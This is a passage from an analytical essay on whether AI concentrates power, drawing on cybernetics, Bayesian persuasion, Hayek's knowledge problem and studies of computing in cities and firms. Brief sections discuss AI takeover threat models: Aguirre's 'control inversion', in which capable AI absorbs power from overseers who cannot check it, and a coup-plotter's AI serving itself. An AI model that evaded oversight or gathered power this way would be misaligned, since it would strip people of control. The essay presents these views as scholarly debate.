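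Unlike a definition, the prediction that entrenchment will follow can be false. If an AI company came to run most of a country's administration, and voters then elected a government that replaced it with a competitor, that would show that even deep dependence can be reversed. But in the worst cases, people would find out whether dependence was reversible only when it was too late to act on the answer. Senator Church's warning about an abyss has the same problem.

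### How this differs from "information is power"

Suppose Ana's delivery company replaces its 200 riders with robots. The company learns nothing new about Ana or anything else, and its power over her Sundays is still 0.7. But it becomes freer, because the riders can no longer strike and their power over it, by Dahl's measure, drops to about zero.

Most of the arguments so far concern what happens when people lose their leverage over a ruler or an employer, and information is secondary. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, expect AI surveillance to help a state predict and shut down unrest, but they think the deeper change is that the state no longer needs the protesters. Stead and Hobbs treat control over what people know as one of four forms of disempowerment, alongside political, economic and military ones.

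"Information is power" is a different claim, that knowing about people gives the holder power over them. Evidence that surveillance makes people more obedient would not tell us whether AI can do a soldier's job, and a government with an automated army would be just as frightening even if surveillance made nobody more obedient. To judge the argument from replacement, we would want to know how much work AI systems can do unaided, and how often refusals by soldiers and officials have stopped a ruler.

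Compute is relevant to both accounts because the chips that run AI systems are in effect a workforce. Control of that workforce could be a distinctive capacity in the full sense, but it would come from commanding labour and would not require holding data about people.

### Power that companies already have

Other critics think that talk of future automation overlooks the power a few large technology companies already have. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, argues that this power comes from controlling data, cloud infrastructure and money, which most other developers have to rent or borrow. On this view, predictions of superintelligence help those companies by making ordinary regulation look petty. The argument depends on the premise that nobody can compete without these companies. A newcomer that built a leading model without a large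 cloud company's chips, money or customers would be evidence against that premise. Even if the premise is true, much of the power in question is ordinary institutional power.

*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by Shoshana Zuboff, gives information a much more central role. She argues that companies such as Google collect far more data about people's behaviour than their services need, and sell predictions based on it. In her account, companies then move from watching people to steering them, because the surest way to make a prediction come true is to influence the behaviour. Her argument depends on this last step, since correct prediction by itself leaves Dahl's M at zero. The step would fail, at least for messages, if well-run trials found that targeted messages changed what people did no more than untargeted ones.

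Evgeny Morozov criticised Zuboff's book in a long review, *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019). He thought her reasoning was circular because she explained companies' data collection by the logic of surveillance capitalism, then treated the data collection as proof of that logic. Ordinary competition for profit might explain the same behaviour. This is a strong criticism of Zuboff's account of companies' motives, but it leaves open whether companies can use the data to steer people. A company that collects data for ordinary commercial reasons can still gain that ability.

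Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, fear that AI will concentrate wealth in a very few companies. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and a journalist who publishes a discovery can't easily charge for it. But a company can make a great deal of money if it can gather everyone's discoveries, process them and control the channels through which people reach them, and AI makes the gathering and processing cheaper. Vincent and colleagues want producers of information to bargain collectively over its use.

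This argument differs from the simple claim that information is power, because it holds that power goes to those with the capital to exploit the information everyone else gives away, which leaves the people who produce it in the weaker position. It predicts that the value of journalists' and researchers' work will collapse. If they began to earn steadily more from AI companies as individuals, without organising, that would show the collapse was not happening.

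### Whether anyone stays in charge

A successful coup leaves somebody in charge, but Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that very capable AI would. On his site, *Keep the Future Human*, he warns in the subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". An owner who is much slower than her AI systems, and understands less, has to rely on them to tell her what they are doing. If competitors are letting their own systems run freely, she can't stop to check without falling behind. Eventually she approves decisions that she has no real means of refusing. The argument depends most on the premise that a less capable overseer cannot control a more capable system. That premise would be weaker if people kept catching and correcting their systems' serious mistakes as the gap in ability widened.

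A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to hand that power over, and can't easily have other people watch it. The absence of human helpers makes the coup possible, but it also removes the people who could have noticed the AI serving itself. This risk should worry anyone planning such a coup, though many past plotters have trusted the wrong allies.

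AI systems might also gain power without people losing much. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the two, mostly assuming that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asking whether this would disempower humans. Aguirre's argument requires both that AI systems gain power and that people lose it.

### Slow adoption and organised resistance

Hadshar agrees that extreme concentration is far from guaranteed and that power might stay spread out by default. AI may turn out less capable than its makers hope, or rivals may keep up with the leader. People who have power now, including voters and the press, will try hard to keep it. Her main reply is that AI might advance too fast for laws and habits to adjust. Epistemic interference could also stop the people with most to lose from noticing what is going on.

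In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a trusted few would itself concentrate power. They think there will be plenty of time to adapt to AI, which they compare with electricity. Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They also expect people to spend more of their working lives supervising AI.

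Slow adoption would badly weaken the coup argument, because armies would have years to test their systems and write rules for them. It would do less damage to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that the change is fast. Their argument depends on competition continuing to push in the same direction. Supervision could guard against disempowerment only if it didn't become a formality, so the supervisors Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have to remain able to say no.

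In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without resisting. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest movements. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was solvent. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them redundant may organise long before it does.

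Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They argue that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and that those who hold out would lose to competitors. This is a reason to expect resistance to fail late in the process. It is less persuasive about the early years, when employers still need the workers who are threatening to strike. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether people resist before their labour loses its value.

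In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) examine the separate steps in longer arguments that AI will lead to catastrophe. They argue that permanent disempowerment requires AI systems to take over important decisions, people to lose meaningful influence as a result, and every realistic way of regaining that influence to disappear. Each step needs its own argument, because people who hand over decisions may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems. By the same reasoning, showing that AI has concentrated power would not show that a catastrophe must follow.

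If each of the three steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 12.5% chance of happening. Those who fear disempowerment can answer that the first step makes the later ones far more likely, because the automation that moves decisions to machines also takes away people's ability to reverse the change through strikes and refusals. If the first step stayed at 50% and the last two rose to 90% each, the total would be about 40%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the example only shows how much the disagreement depends on whether the steps share a cause.

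### What 272 experts thought

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks between September and November 2025. For each risk on which they claimed relevant knowledge, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments took no new precautions specific to AI, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

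Experts gave power centralisation an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new precautions (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%). With precautions, their average estimate was 11%. When all the experts named the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% covers more than AI-enabled dictatorship, because the scale counted more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or worldwide democratic collapse as catastrophic. An expert who expected AI to bankrupt many small businesses could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a coup. Experts also weren't asked what would cause the harm, so their answers can't be used to distinguish the distinctive-capacity claim from the reinforcement claim.

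People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the study's organisers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The ratings may also depend on the arguments above. In discussing why some risks persist despite precautions, the study cites the argument that power is spread out because economies, states and cultures need human labour. If that argument convinced panel members, treating their ratings as further evidence for it would count it twice. The ratings are better evidence of which dangers specialists take seriously and how much they expect precautions to help.

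The forecasts run to 2030, but events by then will provide only weak evidence of their accuracy. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the panel puts it at 18%, and none occurs. The sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the panel gave it 82%, so someone who thought both equally likely to be right beforehand should now give the sceptic about a 55% chance of being right and the panel about 45%.

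## Formal results on information and control

Some claims about information and control are theorems, so they don't need to be tested with randomised trials, which nobody can run on companies with a billion users. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, so the remaining question is whether real companies and governments fit the assumptions.

### Having enough responses

The simplest result comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which describes a game played on a table of outcomes. The first player picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The second player sees the choice and picks a column, which stands for a response. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, which the second player wants to keep steady. Ashby considered tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the second player always gives the same response,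 each disturbance produces a different outcome.

In such a table, one outcome can cover at most one row per column. With nine rows and three columns, each outcome covers at most three rows, so the second player cannot get below 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. If we measure the variety on each side by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, then

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

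Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

Suppose the café owners can resist a higher commission in nine ways, from switching apps to complaining to a newspaper, and the delivery company has three possible responses. If no response has the same effect on two kinds of resistance, the company would need nine responses to make every dispute end the same way. It could instead reduce the owners' options, say with a contract that forbids them to use other apps, but that takes ordinary institutional power. Computing helps more with adding to the company's own responses, since software can prepare a different reply for every café.

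*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article, offers a bacterium as a counterexample to the law. The bacterium can only move more randomly or less randomly, yet it finds food and avoids poison in complicated surroundings. This example is a stronger objection to the slogan that only variety can destroy variety than to the theorem, because Ashby subtracted a further term for disturbances that the surroundings absorb unaided. Most resistance to a company may likewise fade before the company responds.

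### What a bit of information buys

Ashby's second player always sees the first player's move. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) derives a limit on how much such an observation can improve control.

They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions somebody would need, on average, to find out what state a system is in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

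H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A tossed coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit, and two such coins have 2 bits. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a controller C takes a reading of a system X, the mutual information I(X;C) is the uncertainty about X before the reading minus the average uncertainty after it. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

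entropy removed with a reading ≤ entropy removed by the best blind action + I(X;C)

Two lamps in a locked room are each on or off, with all four combinations equally likely, so an operator outside has 2 bits of uncertainty about them. She has one button per lamp, which turns the lamp off if it is on and on if it is off. If she presses the buttons without knowing the lamps' states, the four combinations stay equally likely and 2 bits remain. Suppose a sensor then shows her whether the first lamp is on, and she presses its button only when it is. The first lamp is now certainly off, and she has only 1 bit of uncertainty, about the second. This one bit of information let her remove one bit of uncertainty, as much as the theorem allows. A sensor that was wrong 11% of the time would supply only half a bit and leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty.

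If the first button is broken, the same sensor doesn't help her. She still knows as much about the first lamp, but she can only press the second button, and all four combinations stay equally likely whatever rule she follows. This is a numerical version of Winner's objection about the citrus farmer and the bank, that people need a means of acting on information to benefit from it.

The operator could also do without the sensor if she had a switch that turned the first lamp off whatever its state. Similarly, a government that can impose a curfew does not need files on who was planning to go out.

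One bit can be worth more than this example suggests. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that "the best blind action" has to mean the best from any starting point, including those that only an observer could know about. Suppose a sheep is equally likely to be in any of four fields. One whistle brings it to field 1 if it is in field 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Another brings it to field 1 from field 3 or 4, but sends it from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Either whistle removes half a bit of uncertainty when blown blindly. But if a lookout reports one bit, which pair of fields the sheep is in, the shepherd can choose the right whistle every time. The sheep then always ends up in field 1, which removes all 2 bits of uncertainty. That one bit of information removes 1.5 bits more than blind whistling does, because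 the shepherd already had powerful whistles but didn't know when to use them.

For data, these results fit the reinforcement claim fairly well, since the same data is more useful to a holder who can take more actions. They do not rule out the distinctive-capacity claim. For example, a café owners' association that could organise a one-day closure, but does not know which day would hurt the company most, lacks only information.

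Some systems, such as chaotic ones, also produce new uncertainty. If that uncertainty grows by one bit at every step, Touchette and Lloyd's result means that a controller has to collect at least one bit per step to stop it growing, so old records are of little use. They also describe limiting entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general measures of cost. These results don't cover systems that change their behaviour because they are being watched, as people often do.

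### When other people respond

A person who decides alone cannot expect to lose from free information, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell turned this into an exact comparison of information sources. If adding random noise to one source would reproduce another, then anyone, whatever she wants, can expect to do at least as well with the first source as with the second.

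The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that information can leave people worse off once others respond to it. Suppose two farmers know that the river will flood exactly one of their farms this year, and either is equally likely. The dry farm will earn 100 and the flooded one nothing. If they sign an agreement to share the earnings, each can count on 50. But if a free public forecast names the farm that will flood before they sign, the other farmer will refuse. The forecast doesn't change the farms' total earnings, but before it is released each farmer now faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worse than a certain 50 for anyone who dislikes risk.

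If only one farmer sees the forecast, he signs when his own farm will flood and refuses when it won't, so on average he gets 75 and his neighbour gets 25. He gains 25 at his neighbour's expense, and the total stays the same. His advantage ends once the neighbour notices that he is willing to sign only in years when his own farm will flood.

### The prosecutor who chooses the evidence

A holder of information can act on it and can also decide what other people find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether choosing what others find out can change the decisions of someone who is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the holder is doing.

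In the paper's example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. A prosecutor wants a conviction every time. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which experts to call, and must report the results honestly.

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is the lowest chance at which the judge is assumed to convict, so she convicts all 60.

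No investigation could produce more than 60 convictions. Only 30 people are guilty, and at least half of those she convicts must be guilty, or she would do better to acquit them.

The judge knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, but she can't tell which half. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation produced real information, but only the prosecutor benefited from it.

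By Dahl's measure, the prosecutor's power over the judge is 0.6 if we compare his investigation with none, and 0.3 if we compare it with a perfect one. This is the best formal support for the distinctive-capacity claim, because he has no authority to convict and changes what the judge does only by controlling what she learns. The model doesn't specify where that control comes from. A real prosecutor's right to investigate comes with his office, but the same model would fit a company that bought its monopoly.

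The size of the effect depends heavily on how certain the judge must be to convict. If she requires 90% certainty, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%, of cases, barely more than the 30% he would get from honest work. Robertson studied judges with a strong aversion to convicting the innocent and finds that persuasion still benefits the prosecutor, but only if he does not underestimate that aversion. If he designs his evidence to make her 80% certain and she requires 90%, she never convicts on it.

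The prosecutor also has to know how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption and gives him only the court's record, a 40% conviction rate. If earlier prosecutors all used the trick above, half of the people they convicted were innocent and 20% of defendants were guilty. If they were more honest, more than 20% were guilty, and he cannot tell from the record which is the case.

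Honest reporting seems the least realistic of the assumptions when applied to politics. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes it in a model of a central bank whose leader can sometimes replace the official report with her own message, without the public knowing when. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor sometimes replaces the laboratory's report with one that says "guilty". If he does this in more than three cases in seven, the judge stops convicting anyone, because even a scrupulous laboratory could not make a guilty report believable. A propagandist who controls all the reports may therefore have less influence than one who controls only some of them. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the field, notes that another model gives the same results as a promise of honesty. In that model the sender publicly chooses how much he will find out. He may then withhold any of it, but whatever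 he reveals must be verifiable by others.

### A rival investigator

The prosecutor gets his 60% conviction rate because he is the only one who investigates. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) extends the example to several investigators, each of whom can add to what the judge knows but cannot remove what another has revealed.

Suppose a defence investigator wants acquittals as much as the prosecutor wants convictions. The prosecutor's investigation has incriminated 60 people, 30 of them guilty. The defence orders a test that proves the guilt of two of them. The other 58 include 28 who are guilty, so the chance that any one of them is guilty has dropped from 50% to 48%. The judge acquits all 58, and convictions fall from 60 to 2.

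The prosecutor would answer with a test that clears two innocent people. Exactly half of the remaining 56 are guilty, so the judge would convict them all. The defence would then prove two more people guilty. Each reply removes a few more people from the uncertain group, and the exchange ends only when that group is empty. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits the 70 innocent.

In the actual model both sides choose simultaneously, and the back-and-forth only illustrates why nothing short of full disclosure is stable. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that an outcome can be stable only if it leaves the judge with beliefs at which no investigator would want to provide more information. Here the only such beliefs are certainty of guilt and certainty of innocence.

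This is the clearest formal link between concentration and power. The judge, the law and the defendants are the same in both cases. Convictions are 60% with one investigator and 30% with two. But the proof needs several assumptions:

- Investigations cost nothing.
- Each investigator can run any test at all, including one that builds on the other's results.
- Neither knows anything about the case beforehand that the judge doesn't.
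- They can withhold results, but whatever they do report, they can prove.
- The judge knows which tests they ran, and she understands the results.
- The two want opposite things.

Concentrated data breaks the second assumption. If only the delivery company has the order records, a critic who doubts its figures on café earnings has no data to test them with. In a companion paper, *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that without some restriction on which investigations each party can run, adding a rival can leave the public better or worse informed.

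The last assumption matters just as much, because two prosecutors who both want convictions can stop at 60%. The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to how well they check one another. If five news apps all oppose a tax on apps, readers may learn no more about the tax from all five than from one.

Competition among senders is another remedy, besides opposed interests. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), several senders commit to what they will reveal, and the receiver then picks one of them to deal with. If the senders are even slightly unsure about each other's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information. So a judge who could choose between laboratories might be as well off as one with two opposed investigators, because the laboratories would have to compete for her business.

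Laboratory subjects behave partly as the theory predicts. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. A lone sender used noisy evidence and the receiver followed it, as in the prosecutor's case. Two senders together revealed more and the receiver earned more, but the senders did not disclose everything. Measuring how far real voters and customers move requires trials outside the laboratory.

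### Could one office know enough?

The judge makes a single decision from a single report, but a planner running a whole economy would need far more information. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could collect it all, because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper may know that a steamer is about to sail half empty, but the ship will have left before that information reaches a ministry's statistics. Prices let people respond to such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it, although few of them know about the mine.

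If Hayek was right, dispersed knowledge limits how much anyone can control from the centre, however much formal authority they have. A central planner can give any order but can observe very little of what those orders affect.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could find workable prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967) he wrote that this had become much easier, since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old-fashioned calculating device, though he conceded that some problems might be too complex for any computer. His reply dealt with solving the equations, but Hayek's main worry was where the numbers in them would come from, and even a faster computer can't take account of a steamer that nobody has reported.

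*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) addresses the part that Lange left out. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* summarises its model, in which an organisation has a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs", and the question is who should make the decisions. The locals used to have the advantage because much of their knowledge was tacit and headquarters couldn't have processed it all anyway. AI could weaken both reasons. Ana knows from long experience that rain before noon means more soup and fewer salads, but she has never written this down. A system trained on her orders could learn it without asking her, and could then decide for ten thousand cafés at once.

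Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They consider the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions, but they describe choices and conditions that could still favour decentralisation. They add that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

Inside a firm, this mostly fits the reinforcement claim, because headquarters already had the right to overrule the local manager and AI makes that right worth using. It would be a bigger change if AI also made firms larger and industries more concentrated. But rich firms buy more AI, so growth among firms that use it would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

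The argument assumes a headquarters that wants one thing and acts on what it learns. Where partisan politics prevails, as in the company Kling studied, departments may use shared data mainly against each other. The argument also assumes that local people go on producing knowledge after they have lost the decisions. A manager who expects headquarters to take over her pricing has a reason to keep her best methods out of the system. Even if she hides nothing, she has less reason to develop new ones, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect centralisation to weaken people's incentives to invest in their skills. Headquarters would then be running the cafés on what Ana knew when it stopped listening to her. Old knowledge might be good enough for soup, which changes slowly, but not for filling half-empty steamers, where the facts change quickly.

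## Studies of computers inside organisations

The prediction that machines will centralise decisions in large companies is much older than modern AI. In "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would lead top executives to take back decisions they had delegated, and that many middle managers would lose their standing or their jobs.

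Others expected decentralisation instead. *IT in the 1990s* cites J. F. Burlingame, writing in the same journal in 1961, among those who connected it with information technology.

For a long time the data seemed to contradict Leavitt and Whisler. In *Slimming Management's Midriff*, the management writer Peter Drucker observed that middle management in many companies had been growing three or four times faster than sales. But nearly all of the thousand largest American companies claim to have downsized since the early 1980s, according to *Middle Management Downsizing*, and some people attribute this to information technology. Research on decision-making was also inconsistent. Studies from before 1970 tended to find that computers centralised decisions, while later ones tended to find that computers decentralised them.

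*Middle Management Downsizing* tries to explain the contradiction by also considering how centralised an organisation's decisions are, both in general and about computing. These two factors could well account for it, because a chief executive who controls the computers can buy a system that does middle managers' work, whereas middle managers who control the computers can buy one that needs middle managers to run it.

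John King had already made a related point in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, about disputes over whether organisations should centralise their computing. The two sides argued mostly about efficiency and effectiveness, but he thought they were driven by politics, and above all by the question of control. In 1991 he and Joey George reviewed the debate over the question Leavitt and Whisler had raised, whether computing centralises or decentralises the authority to make decisions.

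### Forty-two city halls

If the effect of computers depends on who is already in charge, it should differ between organisations with different people in charge. American cities allow this comparison because they are governed in different ways. In a council-manager city, the elected council hires a professional manager to run the administration, while in a strong-mayor city an elected mayor runs it. In *The interests served by technological reform*, Kraemer and Dutton (1979) used 42 cities to compare five hypotheses about who gains influence from computing.

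| Hypothesis | Who should gain |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | City managers and other top administrators, who can check on subordinates and find data to support their recommendations |
| Technocratic | Planners and analysts, because they understand the systems |
| Old-style | Elected mayors and councils, who have formal control of the organisation |
| Pluralist | All of these officials, because they all have a say in computing decisions |
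| Reinforcement | Whoever already controls the city government, which varies from city to city |

They also discussed a view close to the no-effect claim, that officials seldom change their minds because of a computer printout.

All 42 cities had more than 50,000 people and used computers, on average somewhat more than a typical city of that size. In 1976 the researchers gave questionnaires to managers, mayors, council members, planners and their staff. Six investigators also visited the cities, spending an average of three person-weeks on each. They interviewed officials, searched archives and wrote a case history, then rated whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official. Two investigators normally covered a city, and they settled disagreements by going back to the case history.

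Officials used the computers less than most of the theories assumed. The cities' "data banks" pooled facts about residents and the local economy, but each kind of official used them routinely in only about one city in ten. Operational systems held records of the government's own spending, staff and workloads, and managers in about half the cities routinely used them to monitor departments and make decisions.

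The investigators judged that computing had changed the influence of at least one official in about 80% of the cities, raising somebody's in 54% and lowering somebody's in 27%. Managers and planners each gained influence in about 27% of the cities, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. Councils did worst, gaining in 5% and losing in 20%. In their summary, Kraemer and Dutton give the figure for planners as "about a third".

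These figures seem to conflict with Kraemer and Dutton's definition of a power shift as a gain that one person makes at another's expense. Adding 54% and 27% gives 81%, so if only about 80% of cities saw any change, hardly any city had both a gainer and a loser. The percentages may come from slightly different sets of cities, or the losers may have been people whom nobody rated. For example, managers clearly gained influence over their subordinates, who had no row of their own in the results.

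### Why reinforcement beat pluralism

Counting the cities where each kind of official gained influence can't settle whether the pluralist hypothesis is right, although the results seemed at first to favour it, since no kind of official gained everywhere and every kind gained somewhere. Suppose managers gain influence in five cities out of ten, and mayors also gain in five. The totals are the same whether both gain in the same five cities, sharing the benefits as pluralists expect, or in different ones, so that each city has a single winner.

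Kraemer and Dutton therefore compared computer use and gains in influence across the different kinds of official. In cities where one kind of official used the computers a lot, the others usually did too. Gains in influence did not follow this pattern. For example, knowing that a city's planners had gained influence was little help in predicting whether its mayor had.

The existing structure of the government was a better guide to who gained influence. Computing tended to shift influence to the mayor in strong-mayor cities and to the manager in council-manager cities. In larger cities, where planners and departments probably already had more autonomy, it tended to shift influence towards them and away from the top manager. Managers were also less likely to gain influence where mayors and councils had a strong say in decisions about computing. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that the people who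 control a city government shape computing to suit themselves.

This is good evidence against the idea that computers favour one profession everywhere, but weaker evidence for reinforcement. With only 42 cities, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.3 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in 20. The investigators also knew each city's form of government when they made their ratings. An investigator who had just spent a week in a city where the manager ran everything might readily believe that the computers had helped the manager.

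The results for councils also seem to contradict the reinforcement hypothesis. In a council-manager city the council hires the manager and is formally in charge, but across all the cities councils lost influence four times as often as they gained it. Kraemer and Dutton suggest that earlier reforms of local government may already have given managers and planners more power than councils. If so, the councils' losses fit the hypothesis. Confirming this would require knowing who actually held power before the computers arrived, but the researchers collected data at only one point in time, a limit they acknowledge. Planners' gains are ambiguous too. Federal grants and stricter reporting requirements were already making planning departments more important, so some of the influence that investigators credited to computers may have come from those changes.

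Other research of the 1970s reached similar conclusions. Kraemer and Dutton cite Alan Westin's case studies of federal, state and local agencies, in which he saw no sign that information specialists were displacing established managers. They also cite a study of the Soviet Union by Hoffman, who expected the party's leaders to use computers to pursue their traditional goals. *Computers and Politics*, the book that Winner relied on, offers limited additional support because it comes from the same 42-city project and Kraemer and Dutton are two of its four authors.

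### When reinforcement changes things

Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, thought that reinforcement need not entrench existing arrangements, although the word suggests that it does. He proposed an "amplification model" of the internet's role in politics. Parties, legislatures and newspapers give people goals and established ways of pursuing them. People take up a new technology when it helps them do what they were already trying to do, so the internet mostly amplifies existing forces. But it amplifies some more than others, and many of them conflict, so the result can be something new that nobody planned.

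Agre gives elections as an example. Candidates compete for voters in the middle, and cheaper, better opinion research helps them find those voters, so elections should become closer. But a party that controls districting can use similar research to draw districts that are rarely competitive. He thought the second effect far outweighed the first in such districts. Politicians' aims have not changed, but a voter in a safe district now has very little influence over who wins.

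As Agre describes it, the reinforcement model predicts that the basic structure of power will survive a new technology. His own model leaves open whether it will, because a weak group that was well placed to use the technology could overtake a stronger one. Computing would then have created a new holder of power by strengthening an ambition the group already had. Agre's model is hard to refute, because if some force fails to grow after the internet arrives, one can always say that another force overwhelmed it. Agre claimed only to offer tools for analysis and said he did not need to show that his model made better predictions.

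### Nurses and ambassadors

One problem with Leavitt and Whisler's question is that "computers" covers tools that may have opposite effects. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) opens with the examples of ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, ambassadors made major decisions alone because consulting the government at home was so difficult. Now ministers make those decisions and ambassadors speak for them. Nurses, however, now decide more themselves, and can diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

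The theory behind this is that anyone facing a hard problem can either learn to solve it or refer it to somebody who knows how. Tools that make learning easier should leave more decisions with local staff, as happened with the nurses, while tools that make it easier to refer problems to others should shift decisions to headquarters, as happened with the ambassadors.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were doing. Data on each firm's technology came from a company that sells it to computer manufacturers.

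The main information tool was enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which joins a firm's records on orders, stocks, staff and finance in one system. The main communication tool was an intranet, a private network between a firm's sites. Among firms of similar size in the same industry and country, plant managers with ERP had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy, and those with an intranet had almost exactly that much less. If autonomy follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.19 standard deviations moves an average plant manager to about the 58th percentile, a noticeable but modest change.

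The pattern was similar for shop-floor workers. Design and manufacturing software raised the estimated chance that workers mostly set their own pace and tasks by about ten percentage points, a large change given that only about 8% of plants allowed this at all. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' autonomy, but in the main comparison the effect was too uncertain to rule out chance. The number of computers per employee had no clear relation to plant managers' autonomy, which is another reason to be careful about inferring control from a count of machines. Bloom and colleagues expected this result, since a computer makes it easier both to learn things and to ask others.

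Firms that already trust their plant managers might also be more willing to buy them good software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the fact that SAP, the leading seller of ERP, developed in the small German town of Walldorf, and that firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP. Distance from Walldorf presumably has no other effect on how far a firm trusts its plant managers, so if managers nearer the town have more autonomy, the software is the likely cause. This method, applied to 161 firms in continental Europe, gave an estimate of about 1.9 standard deviations, ten times the original figure. A similar method that used the price of private telephone lines also gave a much larger effect for intranets. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Such large increases are hard to take at face value, and Bloom and colleagues admit that distance and telephone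 line prices predict adoption less strongly than they would like.

Even if ERP does give plant managers more autonomy, autonomy is not quite the same as power. Head office can let a plant manager buy a machine without asking, and can later withdraw that right. ERP also shows head office what is happening at the plant, including some of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no centre could collect, which may be part of why head office is willing to delegate. Plant managers can therefore make more decisions while head office keeps control. AI might shift decisions in either direction. A system that answers a mechanic's questions helps the mechanic decide, as the nurse's tools do, while one that refers every unusual repair to headquarters moves the decision there, much as the telephone did for the ambassador.

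### Computers in lorries

Truck drivers are a clearer case of a company using data to change people's behaviour. Some American drivers own their trucks and others drive a company's. Owners pay for damage from careless driving, so they have a reason to take care. Employees have less reason, and on long journeys their employers used to have little idea how they were driving. But a driver who owns his truck can use it to bargain with the company for better terms.

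On-board computers changed this balance by recording how people drove. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2004) found that drivers were more likely to own their trucks on long hauls than on short ones, and that driver ownership fell as the computers spread, particularly on the longer hauls. In an earlier version (2000), they reported that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with the computers. They thought the technology might lead to less independent contracting and larger firms.

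This looks like power by Dahl's measure, since the drivers took more care than they would have if unobserved (unless companies put the computers in the trucks of drivers who were already careful). It is less clear that the drivers were worse off, because some may have been glad to swap a truck and its repair bills for a steady wage.

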